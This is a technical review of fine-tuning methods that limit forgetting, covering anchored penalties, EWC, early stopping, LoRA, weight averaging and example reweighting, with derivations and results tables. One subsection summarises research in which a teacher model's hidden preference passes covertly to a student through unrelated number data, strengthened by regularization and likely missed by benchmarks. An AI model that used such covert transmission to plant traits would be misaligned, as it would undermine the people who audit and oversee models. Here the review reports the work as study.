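If the tasks have the same right answer, the best penalty is proportional to H₁, as in the derivation of EWC. If they differ, the best penalty levels off as H₁ grows, at the value σ²/ζ that Hao and colleagues found for the anchored penalty. When pre-training data are plentiful, most directions that matter upstream are near this limit, and a penalty proportional to H₁ would hold the weights that pre-training determined best far too tightly for the new task. Preserving the old task is a separate reason to weight by H₁, because upstream damage along each axis is proportional to H₁.

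Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, analyse any number of tasks that share the same right weights, assuming that all the covariances have the same axes. Along each axis, the best total penalty for a new task is the sum of nH over the earlier tasks, plus σ² divided by the squared distance between the initial weight and the right one. With these penalties, the error never rises from one task to the next, and it ends slightly below that of an unpenalised regression on all the data at once. If the tasks have the same number of examples, dropping the σ² term gives a published variant of EWC that adds up the Fisher matrices of past tasks.

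Zhao and colleagues prove that a penalty with a single strength λ for all weights can be arbitrarily worse than a matrix penalty. Their proof uses two tasks and two weights, where each task covers one weight well and the other poorly. They also ran simulations with 20 tasks, 200 weights and 150 examples per task. When all tasks had the same input covariance, the equal-strength penalty's error fell as tasks accumulated but stayed above the matrix penalty's. When each task had its own randomly chosen set of strong inputs, the equal-strength penalty's error barely fell, while the matrix penalty's error still approached that of joint training.

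Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, study a different source of inequality. In their model, the data cover all weights equally well, but some weights may need to move further than others. They derive a formula for the error under any diagonal penalty and use it to show that equal strength is optimal only if every weight starts equally far from its correct value. This is the earlier condition that ζ should be the same in every direction, which they prove is necessary as well as sufficient.

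A penalty of equal strength on every weight performs badly when only a few weights need to change. With half as many noiseless examples as weights, the best equal-strength penalty spreads the correction over all the weights and leaves half of the squared error. A diagonal penalty that frees the few relevant weights and nearly freezes the others can reduce the error almost to zero. Karpel and Soudry prove that the first error can be arbitrarily many times larger than the second. In a test on images of handwritten digits with artificial labels, their best diagonal penalty clearly outperformed equal strength when 100 weights had a true value of 1 and the rest were zero, but it had no advantage when all the true weights were 1.

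However, setting the diagonal penalty in these comparisons requires knowing which weights the downstream task needs to change. EWC's Fisher values contain only upstream information, so the theorem does not imply that EWC would find the right weights. A penalty on the absolute distance |θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|, which tends to keep most weights exactly at their pre-trained values, does not require this knowledge. Li and colleagues tried it on image networks, where it performed worse than L2-SP and in one case worse than weight decay. They attribute this to the optimiser, which handles the sharp corner in this penalty poorly.

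### One strength for a long sequence of tasks

The penalties of Zhao and colleagues grow with each new task. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* instead derives the best fixed strength for a whole sequence of T tasks, each anchored to the weights from the task before. Every task has n examples and d weights, with n/d close to a constant α of at most 1, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. The right weights can differ between tasks. The expected error, averaged over all the tasks, has four terms:

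- accumulated label noise, σ²c(1 − a^T)/(1 − a)
- the mean squared distance between the last task's right weights and those of every task in the sequence
- an interaction between the last task's deviation from the average task and earlier changes in the right weights
- the combined effect of all pairs of changes from one task to the next, with older changes counting less

Here a is the average share of an old squared error that remains after one more task, and c is the amount of noise that each task adds. Both depend on λ and α. After a single task, the formula reduces to σ²c + a‖w₀ − w₁‖², where w₀ is the starting point and w₁ is the correct weights. This is the downstream error of the one-weight model, extended to many weights.

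The best strength follows from a short calculation if all tasks have the same right answer w\* and training starts from zero. The penalty in the paper is λd times the squared distance. When λ is large, each task moves the weights about α/λ of the way to its own estimate. After T tasks, the remaining initial error is ‖w\*‖² × e^(−2αT/λ), and the noise adds about σ²/(2λ). A larger λ reduces the noise but slows learning, and the sum is lowest at

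λ\* ≈ 2αT / ln(4αT‖w\*‖²/σ²)

This grows as T/ln T. If the right weights vary at random around a common mean, the variation acts as additional noise in the logarithm. Without noise or variation, the best λ goes to zero, as does σ²/ζ when σ² is zero.

The paper recommends tuning λ on a short sequence and then scaling it in proportion to T, for example multiplying the best value for 10 tasks by 100 for 1,000 tasks. This rule drops the logarithm from the formula for λ, which can greatly increase the error. With α = 0.6 and ‖w\*‖² = σ², the formula gives 3.8 for 10 tasks and 154 for 1,000, an increase by a factor of only 41. By the same approximation, multiplying by 100 would make the error about twelve times the minimum. The paper drops the logarithm because other unknown quantities inside it may be large enough to make it nearly constant. Karpel and Soudry keep the logarithm in their corresponding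 rule for step sizes.

The predicted scaling also appeared in small neural networks trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 20% of the labels flipped. The exact best values differed from the formula because neighbouring pixels are correlated. All the tasks used the same 500 images and differed only in their labels, so this experiment tests how well a penalty averages out noise over time, not whether it protects skills that the new inputs never exercise.

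### Image networks

Li and colleagues compared the penalties on two versions of ResNet-101, a standard image network, one pre-trained to recognise objects (ImageNet) and the other to recognise scenes (Places 365). They fine-tuned the object network to recognise dog breeds or a different collection of objects (Caltech 256), and the scene network to recognise indoor scenes. To measure forgetting, they put the original last layer back on the fine-tuned network and tested it on the upstream task. The table gives target accuracy, then the percentage points of upstream accuracy lost.

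| Downstream task | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 (lost 24.1) | 84.2 (lost 5.3) | 84.0 (lost 4.9) |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 (lost 14.1) | 85.1 (lost 4.7) | 85.1 (lost 4.2) |
| Caltech, 30 images per class | 81.5 (lost 15.4) | 83.5 (lost 4.2) | 83.3 (lost 3.6) |
| Caltech, 60 images per class | 85.3 (lost 16.9) | 86.4 (lost 3.6) | 86.0 (lost 3.2) |

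Penalising distance from the pre-trained weights instead of from zero improved every downstream score and reduced the upstream loss by two thirds to four fifths. The downstream gain on Caltech was 2.0 points with 30 images per class and 1.1 with 60, as expected if the penalty mainly reduces noise. The advantage over weight decay is much clearer than in the language-model experiments of Hao and colleagues, where weight decay often scored higher. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues tuned each penalty by cross-validation.

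Fisher weighting did not improve target accuracy, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suggest that the weighting matters less when only the new task counts. The formula for the best penalty along each axis supports this, because on the plateau the best penalty for the downstream task no longer depends on H₁. Fisher weighting reduced the loss of upstream accuracy by only about half a point more than L2-SP did. It might have helped more at other values of λ, since they chose λ for target accuracy rather than retention.

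Brief retraining may recover some of the lost upstream accuracy, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, because the original last layer may no longer match its input features.

### Low-rank updates of Llama

Sliwa and colleagues applied a diagonal Laplace penalty to LoRA, which keeps each pre-trained weight matrix fixed and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. The method needs Fisher values only for B and A, so it takes little compute. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and measured upstream accuracy as the average over three commonsense and science benchmarks. They estimated the Fisher values from a single batch of four examples per benchmark.

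| Penalty | λ | Upstream accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Equal strength | 0.00001 | 62.4 | 26.2 |
| Laplace | 1 | 62.7 | 26.2 |
| Equal strength | 0.001 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Laplace | 1,000 | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Equal strength | 0.01 | 65.7 | 19.1 |
| Laplace | 100,000 | 65.7 | 24.9 |

At weak settings the two penalties performed about equally well. At an upstream accuracy of 65.7, the Laplace penalty was 5.8 points better on GSM8K. That gap is large compared with the standard deviations of the GSM8K scores, which range from 0.7 to 2.8 points, although each score comes from only three seeds.

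The Laplace penalty's advantage carried over only partly to MATH, a harder set of maths problems. The strongest Laplace penalty gave 65.9% upstream and 6.6% on MATH, compared with 65.7% and 7.6% for an equal-strength penalty. At moderate strength, the Laplace penalty did better on both measures, with 63.2% and 9.9% compared with 61.2% and 8.6%. Sliwa and colleagues' claim that their method is better at almost every trade-off is therefore too strong for this dataset.

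An appendix repeats the experiment on the larger Llama-3.1-8B. By the end of training, the Laplace penalty had reduced forgetting, and target accuracy was 8 points higher than with plain LoRA. On validation questions, the setting that best preserved upstream accuracy had a smaller advantage over plain LoRA on the target task, at 38.5% compared with 37.0%. The improvement on both tasks suggests that plain LoRA had overadapted.

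Curvature may not explain the whole difference between the two penalties. LoRA starts with B at zero, and Sliwa and colleagues estimate the Fisher values at that point. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model's outputs, so the gradients for A are zero and the Laplace penalty does not restrain A. The equal-strength penalty restrains both matrices. A comparison with an equal-strength penalty on B alone would separate the effect of curvature from the effect of restraining A.

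A Fisher estimate from only one of the benchmarks, WinoGrande or ARC, reduced forgetting on all three. This is encouraging for developers who have no access to the pre-training data, but the benchmarks are similar, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty would protect, for example, a language missing from the estimate. A Fisher approximation that includes some interactions between weights brought no improvement. Sliwa and colleagues suspect that LoRA's low-rank structure cancels much of the extra information.

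### A revision of EWC

Many implementations of EWC use the correct label from the data instead of drawing one from the model's predictions. This gives the empirical Fisher, which can differ greatly from the true Fisher. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the empirical Fisher gives almost no weight to examples that the model already fits well. In a two-class problem where the model gives the correct label probability 1 − ε, the squared gradient with respect to the model's output scores is 2ε². An example whose correct label has probability 50% therefore counts 2,500 times as much as one whose correct label has probability 99%. With labels drawn from the model, the average squared gradient is 2ε(1 − ε), and the ratio is about 25.

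The consequence is most extreme in realisable regression. A perfect fit makes every error zero, so the empirical Fisher is also zero and the penalty disappears, although a penalty using the true Fisher matrix would prevent forgetting completely.

Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient. The penalty then depends on how far the output moves in the direction that changes the loss, regardless of the size of the original error. For linear regression with a single output, this recovers the feature covariance H₁, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the change raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Variants of the method matched or improved on EWC in tests on image segmentation, language, forecasting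 and image generation.

This flaw can't explain why Fisher weighting added so little for Li and colleagues, because they computed the Fisher by averaging over the model's own predictions. It could affect the Laplace penalty for LoRA, which uses the empirical Fisher.

### Penalties and hidden traits

Keeping weights near their pre-trained values does not guarantee that a model's unrelated behaviour stays the same. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied a case where penalties made an unwanted change larger, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone and asked it to name its favourite animal. Students trained this way often acquire the teacher's preference, although the training data never mention cats.

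With 10,000 training examples, a student with a large LoRA update (rank 256, where the rank is the width of the thin matrices) barely acquired the teacher's preference. When Feng and colleagues penalised the absolute or squared size of the LoRA weights, the student acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more strongly. These penalties pull the student toward the pre-trained model, because a LoRA update of zero leaves the model unchanged. They had a similar effect when the teacher answered ordinary instructions and filters removed every answer that referred to its preference.

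For each setting, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer while the student still wrote coherently, and they also tuned the penalties. Their results therefore show that penalties can amplify a hidden trait, but not how often this happens with the learning rates and penalties a developer would normally choose.

Feng and colleagues propose that penalties favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. The trait would then be a form of upstream bias, because it comes from a systematic pattern in the teacher's data. Their finding that more distinct examples also strengthen the trait fits this reading.

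The linear theory does not simply predict the amplification. An anchored penalty shortens the step along every axis of the fine-tuning data, so an unrelated output can change more only if the movements that the penalty suppresses would otherwise have offset the rest. General benchmarks would probably not detect the change, since a model's favourite animal can change without lowering its score.

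## Early stopping, low-rank updates and weight averaging

Fine-tuning can stay close to the pre-trained weights without adding a penalty to the loss. Developers can stop training early, restrict the weight update to a low-rank matrix, or average the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones. These methods limit movement along different directions in weight space, so they preserve performance on the upstream task to different degrees.

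### How far a limited number of steps goes

Consider gradient descent along one axis of the fine-tuning data, where the inputs have mean square h. Each step of size η removes a share ηh of the remaining distance to the fully fine-tuned weight. After N steps, the weight has moved a fraction

1 − (1 − ηh)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−ηNh)

of the way, where the approximation holds for small steps. The anchored ridge penalty moves it h/(h + λ) of the way. The two agree in weak directions if λ = 1/(ηN), and the table compares them at that setting.

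| ηNh | Fraction moved, early stopping | Fraction moved, ridge | Penalty equivalent to early stopping, as a multiple of 1/(ηN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.951 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.0005 |

Early stopping and a ridge penalty toward the pre-trained weights both limit how far the weights move in directions about which the new data contain little information. Early stopping allows more movement in directions about which the data contain a lot of information, but it never moves the weights more than 30% further than the matching ridge penalty does.

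The last column follows from a theorem by Zhao and colleagues. They prove that early stopping and a matrix penalty produce exactly the same weights if the penalty along each axis is

λ = h(1 − ηh)^N / (1 − (1 − ηh)^N)

The result allows a different step size η for each axis and holds for a sequence of tasks, even if their axes differ. With a single step size, the equivalent penalty varies with h, so plain early stopping does not in general match a penalty with a single λ. If the tasks share their axes, a separate step size for each axis can reach the same low error as the best matrix penalty. But choosing these step sizes requires the input covariances of the earlier tasks, which plain early stopping does not use.

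In the earlier example with one strong and one weak direction, the best stopping time for the downstream task moves the strong weight 81% of the way and the weak one 10%, while the best penalty moves them 80% and 20%. Downstream errors are almost equal, at 0.253 for early stopping and 0.250 for the penalty, but early stopping has a lower upstream error, at 0.86 compared with 1.00. Both methods forget far less than the best weight average, which has an upstream error of 2.89.

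### The best step size for a long sequence of tasks

Karpel and Soudry derived the best fixed step size for T tasks with N gradient steps each. In the simplest case, all tasks have the same right weights w\*, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and there are α examples per weight. When steps are small, each task moves the weights about Nη of the way to its own estimate. After T tasks, the remaining initial error is ‖w\* − w₀‖² × e^(−2NηT), and label noise adds about σ²Nη/(2α). The sum is lowest at

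η\* ≈ ln(4αT‖w\* − w₀‖²/σ²) / (2NT)

which falls as ln T/(NT). Karpel and Soudry prove that the resulting error matches that of the best equal-strength penalty up to a correction of order 1/T. The match is so close because, over many tasks, each one should move the weights only slightly, and for small movements early stopping and ridge are nearly the same method. Substituting α/λ for Nη turns this formula into the one for the best penalty. Early stopping is also cheaper, since a penalised loss has to be minimised fully on every task.

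They suggest finding the best step size on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 0.03 for 1,000 tasks. This rule keeps T inside the logarithm but drops the other constants there. In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and ‖w\* − w₀‖² = σ², the exact factor is 0.0245, and the rule raises the error by about 10%, far less than the corresponding rule for the penalty did.

### Learning rates in language models

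The one-weight model predicts that, near the downstream optimum, step length affects forgetting far more than it affects the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports experiments that show this pattern. In language models fine-tuned for two epochs, higher learning rates improved performance on the new task up to a point but also increased forgetting. On science questions and tool use, some learning rates came within 3 percentage points of the best downstream result but differed sharply in forgetting, and the worst of them lost more than 12 points of upstream performance. Choosing the learning rate by downstream score alone therefore gives little protection against heavy forgetting.

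Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, vary the rate during training instead. They prove that the rise in upstream loss from one step is at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where L is the loss on the current batch and the constants depend on the network. The proof expands the log-probability of an upstream example in powers of the weight change. In plain gradient descent this change is η times the gradient, and the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L. Their schedule, FINCH, therefore sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, so that it doubles when the loss falls from 4 to 1. In practice they smooth the loss over recent batches and cap the rate.

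In one test, Prashant and colleagues taught two models facts about 200 invented authors, tuning each method for downstream accuracy. The table gives accuracy on questions about the authors and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, upstream change | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, upstream change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
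| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Plain, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Anchored penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the original model | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| Down-weighting hard examples (FLOW) | 77.5 | −8.0 | 76.0 | −12.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Summed over three tasks and both models, benchmark scores fall by 61.9 points with plain fine-tuning and by 3.9 with FINCH. The paper's headline figure of 93% less forgetting comes from these totals, in which gains in one setting offset losses in another.

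The linear theory does not predict this advantage. For small steps in linear regression, the final weights depend only on the sum of the step sizes, so a schedule that starts slowly and speeds up gives the same model as a constant rate with the same sum. The bound does not fully explain the result either, because it assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a version of Adam, whose steps are about as large on high-loss batches as on low-loss ones. With Adam, FINCH resembles a long warm-up, which may protect the model for a different reason.

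Part of the advantage may also come from the table including only two learning rates for plain fine-tuning, one chosen for downstream accuracy and one very small. Fine-tuning at a rate between them might have taught the model most of the new facts with much less forgetting.

### Low rank does not mean a short distance

LoRA's update to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 update has 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. The rank limits how many independent directions the update can use, but not how far the weights move.

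For example, suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the upstream inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The mean squared change in the layer's outputs is then the sum of the squared changes to its weights. Adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry of the weight matrix is a rank-100 update whose squared entries sum to 1. Adding 3 to a single entry is only a rank-1 update, but its squared entries sum to 9, so the mean squared change in the upstream outputs is nine times as large.

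Training also favours update directions that most help the new task, and the old task may depend on those same directions. The linear regressions in earlier sections can't show any effect of rank because they have a single output. Their weights form a matrix with one row, so every update has rank 1.

In *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) pre-train one attention layer, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. They then fine-tune its weight matrix by fitting a rank-one update, ww^T, to a much smaller dataset. The correct matrix for the fine-tuning task is the one for pre-training plus a rank-one term. They expect the fine-tuned model to do worse on pre-training data because the learned term "acts like noise" there.

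Their formulas give the size of this effect when the layer's activation function is linear. If sequences have T tokens and q is the mean squared entry of w, the cross terms average to zero and

forgetting = q²(T + 1)/T

The direction of w does not affect the upstream error, because upstream inputs in this model vary equally in all directions. Only the size of the update matters, so a penalty on w would reduce forgetting, whereas the rank is already as low as possible. Perfect fine-tuning gives q = 1, and with three tokens the upstream error still rises by 4/3. Although the update resembles noise in the upstream task, this forgetting is entirely upstream bias and would remain with perfect fine-tuning data.

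### Does LoRA forget less?

The belief that it does comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of instructions and answers. The table gives the best downstream scores and the average upstream score on three commonsense and science benchmarks late in training. The two kinds of score are not always from the same checkpoint.

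| Training data | Downstream, full | Downstream, LoRA (rank 256) | Upstream, full | Upstream, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did after training on code, but hardly any more after training on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so they also compared forgetting at equal levels of learning. In that comparison, LoRA looked better for code, while full fine-tuning looked better for mathematics. LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout. But weight decay pulls weights toward zero, so this result is weak evidence about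 how LoRA compares with a penalty that pulls them toward their pre-trained values.

In the experiments that first showed LoRA learning less and forgetting less, each method's learning rate was chosen for its downstream score. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, chose rates the same way and reproduced the finding. They then compared checkpoints from a range of learning rates, on GPT-2-small and on Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held when full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pre-training; plain stochastic gradient descent forgot far more for the same amount of learning. Among the LoRA runs, higher ranks generally gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting, whereas one would expect lower ranks to do better if low rank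 itself protected the model.

Other comparisons disagree about whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports comparable forgetting from both. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model, forgot an average of 19.9% while learning a series of tasks with full fine-tuning, but only 0.6% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still gave higher final accuracy over all the tasks, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, so LoRA's low forgetting partly reflects how little it had learned.

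Low-rank methods can differ more from each other in how much they forget than LoRA does from full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six kinds of small trainable update, or adapter, at equal capacity and learning rate. PiSSA, which starts the thin matrices from the strongest components of the pre-trained weights, forgot the most in all 29 mathematics comparisons and all 10 coding comparisons. When each method used the learning rate that gave it the best downstream score, LoRA most often had the lowest forgetting.

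In *Least but not Last* (2026), however, forgetting on one dataset was 4.55 with PiSSA, 5.30 with full fine-tuning and 6.62 with LoRA. Starting from components of medium strength reduced it to between 2.1 and 2.8, with slightly higher downstream accuracy. On another dataset, forgetting was 0.43 with LoRA and 2.69 with full fine-tuning. Neither low rank nor any one starting point reliably prevents forgetting.

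Some of LoRA's protection against forgetting may come from the weights it leaves frozen. LoRA normally does not train the output embeddings, where Han and colleagues found much of the damage from training on Korean. When they trained these weights alongside LoRA, forgetting increased 23-fold, and raising Adam's epsilon largely prevented the increase.

### Averaging with the pre-trained model

Weight averaging shortens the step by the same factor in every direction. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman et al.) introduced it for fine-tuned image classifiers as WiSE-FT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) applied it to language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Averaging the weights from before and after this training gave a better trade-off between alignment and retained abilities than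 the other methods tested.

In the one-weight model, both error curves are parabolas. When fine-tuning noise is small, averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally should therefore undo three quarters of the forgetting and give up one quarter of the downstream gain. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* contains the numbers needed to check this. The table below shows how two language models trained on mathematics score on school maths problems (GSM8K), programming (MBPP) and general knowledge (MMLU). The last row gives the upstream accuracy of an image network after fine-tuning on six other datasets.

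| Model and test | Before | After | Predicted halfway | Actual halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K (downstream) | 24.5 | 63.4 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 28.4 | 16.8 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 49.6 | 45.6 | 48.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K (downstream) | 26.0 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MBPP | 38.0 | 17.8 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 54.3 | 45.3 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
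| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 79.0 | 36.9 | 68.5 | 61.7 |

The predictions for the language models are within two points of the measured results. Accuracy differs from squared error, so the close fit may be partly luck. The image network recovered much less than predicted. On GSM8K, the halfway average lost about 10 points compared with full fine-tuning. If these models were overadapted at all, the halfway average moved them back much too far. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, by contrast, averaging raised downstream scores.

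Averaging works only if the models between the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights are also good. For this, the upstream loss need only rise steadily along the straight line from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned weights. Neural networks don't always meet this condition. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (−1, −1), but the average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Fine-tuning makes such cases less likely because it starts from the pre-trained weights and usually moves a short distance. With LoRA, the product of the thin matrices should be scaled by τ, the weight on the fine-tuned model, because scaling both matrices by τ multiplies the update by τ².

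Prashant and colleagues' results look like a failure of this condition. In their table, averaging led to 15.7 and 20.2 points of forgetting, more than plain fine-tuning did. If they averaged from the same fine-tuned model as in the plain fine-tuning row, the upstream scores must have been worse between the endpoints than at either of them. A simpler explanation is that tuning for downstream accuracy led them to average from a more aggressively fine-tuned model. We can't tell from the table alone which explanation is right.

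### Choosing how far to go back

If the downstream loss is roughly a parabola in τ, three evaluations are enough to find its lowest point. With losses L₀ for the pre-trained model, L½ for the halfway average and L₁ for the fine-tuned model,

τ\* = (3L₀ − 4L½ + L₁) / (4(L₀ − 2L½ + L₁))

In the one-weight example with ζ = 1 and v = 0.5, the three losses are 1, 0.375 and 0.5, which give the correct value of 2/3. The losses should be measured on validation data, because fitting the noise lowers the training loss.

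This value is best for the downstream task alone, but a slightly smaller one is usually a good compromise. In the one-weight model, a value 10% smaller reduces forgetting by 19% and raises downstream error by only 1% of the upstream error at τ\*. If the two errors matter equally, the best value is half of τ\*, by the midpoint result. Anyone with upstream test data can measure both error curves and choose a trade-off.

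### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Averaging fine-tuned models with one another reduces randomness without pulling the weights back toward their pre-trained values. In the one-weight model, the average of K runs on fresh data has an upstream error of ζ + v/K and a downstream error of v/K. The table again uses ζ = 1 and v = 0.5.

| Model | Upstream error | Downstream error |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1.5 | 0.5 |
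| Average of four runs | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Average of very many runs | 1 | 0 |
| One run averaged with the pre-trained model, τ = 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Average of four runs, then averaged with the pre-trained model, τ = 8/9 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

Averaging more runs never reduces forgetting below the upstream bias of 1. Averaging with the pre-trained model reduces both bias and variance upstream but adds bias downstream. The four runs together use four times as much data as one run. A single run on all of that data would have the same variance, v/4, so splitting a fixed dataset into separate runs gains nothing here.

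With more weights than examples, averaging runs reduces the error from which inputs each run happened to receive, as well as the error from label noise. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions and each run has half as many examples as weights. Each run then fits the new task fully along a random half of the directions and does not move along the rest. If D is the total squared distance between the right upstream and downstream weights, and σ² is the variance of the label noise, one run has an expected upstream error of about D/2 + σ². The average of many runs moves halfway in every direction, so its upstream error is D/4. Averaging therefore halves the forgetting even when the labels are noiseless. The remaining D/4 is systematic, so averaging more runs does not remove it.

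Averaging runs on the same examples with different random seeds is a weaker substitute. In linear regression, training to a perfect fit from the same starting point gives the same weights every time, so averaging changes nothing. Neural networks do reach different weights, but averaging them removes only the randomness of training and leaves the noise in the shared labels.

### Giving hard examples less weight

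Another way to reduce the influence of bad labels is to weaken the examples that disagree most with the pre-trained model. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* introduces such a method, FLOW, which multiplies each example's loss by

exp(−ℓ/m)

where ℓ is the pre-trained model's loss on that example and m is the median of these losses. The weights stay fixed throughout training. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median gets 0.05.

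Suppose that changing a single parameter by 1 would fit 90% of the labels, and that the other 10% are wrong and would need a change of 10. Least squares moves the parameter by 1.9. The median squared error before fine-tuning is 1, so FLOW gives the examples with wrong labels a sample weight of e^(−100) and moves the parameter by almost exactly 1.

If the requested changes vary around a mean d with ordinary Gaussian noise of variance σ², FLOW's change approaches d × m/(m + 2σ²) as the dataset grows. This falls short of d even with unlimited data, whereas the effect of a ridge penalty of fixed total strength disappears as data accumulate. FLOW therefore suits occasional gross errors better than steady noise.

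The paper's own theory concerns forgetting and assumes that labels have no noise. The pre-trained model then has its highest losses on inputs where the two tasks differ most, and giving these inputs less weight slows the move from the pre-trained weights toward the downstream ones. If the input features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, setting m to the median cuts the speed in this direction to about 8% of normal. Training still converges to the same weights, because the correct downstream weights have zero loss on every example, however much each example counts. In this setting, FLOW therefore prevents forgetting only if training also stops early.

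On the image network, FLOW had an upstream accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 36.9% for plain fine-tuning and 61.7% for the halfway average. Its downstream accuracy was 86.3%, lower than plain fine-tuning (91.8%) but higher than the halfway average (81.4%). On the Llama model, FLOW reduced the programming score from 38.0 to 36.0, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 17.8, but FLOW scored 1.4 points lower than plain fine-tuning on GSM8K. An anchored penalty scored slightly higher than FLOW on GSM8K (66.9 compared with 65.6) but lower on programming (33.6 compared with 36.0).

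A high loss can also mean that an example is correct and new, and the pre-trained model's loss alone cannot distinguish such an example from a mislabelled one. In the test on facts about invented authors, which the model could not have known beforehand, FLOW scored 6 to 7 points lower than plain fine-tuning. It forgot slightly less than plain fine-tuning on Qwen and more on Llama.

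## Constraining outputs instead of weights

An anchored penalty limits how far the weights move, but forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs change. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and pre-training ends at a = b = 1. Moving to a = 2 and b = ½ changes no output, while moving to a = 1.5 and b = 1 makes every output 50% larger. Yet the penalty is five times as high for the first move, because its squared distance from the pre-trained weights is 1.25 rather than 0.25.

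*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested how well different measures of distance between the original and fine-tuned models predict forgetting, using about 500 training runs per method on small image networks. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the Fisher-weighted distance that EWC penalises explained 58%. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs explained 96%.

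If the base model gives each possible output probability p and the fine-tuned model gives it q, the KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outputs. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% and 50% to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.51. In linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared difference between the two models' predictions divided by 2σ², so a KL penalty penalises changes in predictions. Its effect depends on which inputs it is computed on.

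### Replay as a penalty weighted by H₁

Replay mixes upstream examples into the fine-tuning data. In linear regression, as *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) sets out, the expected loss on a task is a squared distance from that task's best weights, weighted by its feature covariance. Up to a constant, replay with strength μ therefore minimises

downstream loss + μ(θ − θ₁)ᵀ H₁ (θ − θ₁)

where θ₁ is the right upstream weights. This is a full-matrix penalty, centred on θ₁ rather than on the pre-trained weights θ₀. If the pre-trained model's own predictions replace the true labels, the centre moves to θ₀. True labels let fine-tuning correct the pre-trained model's errors, whereas its own predictions preserve them.

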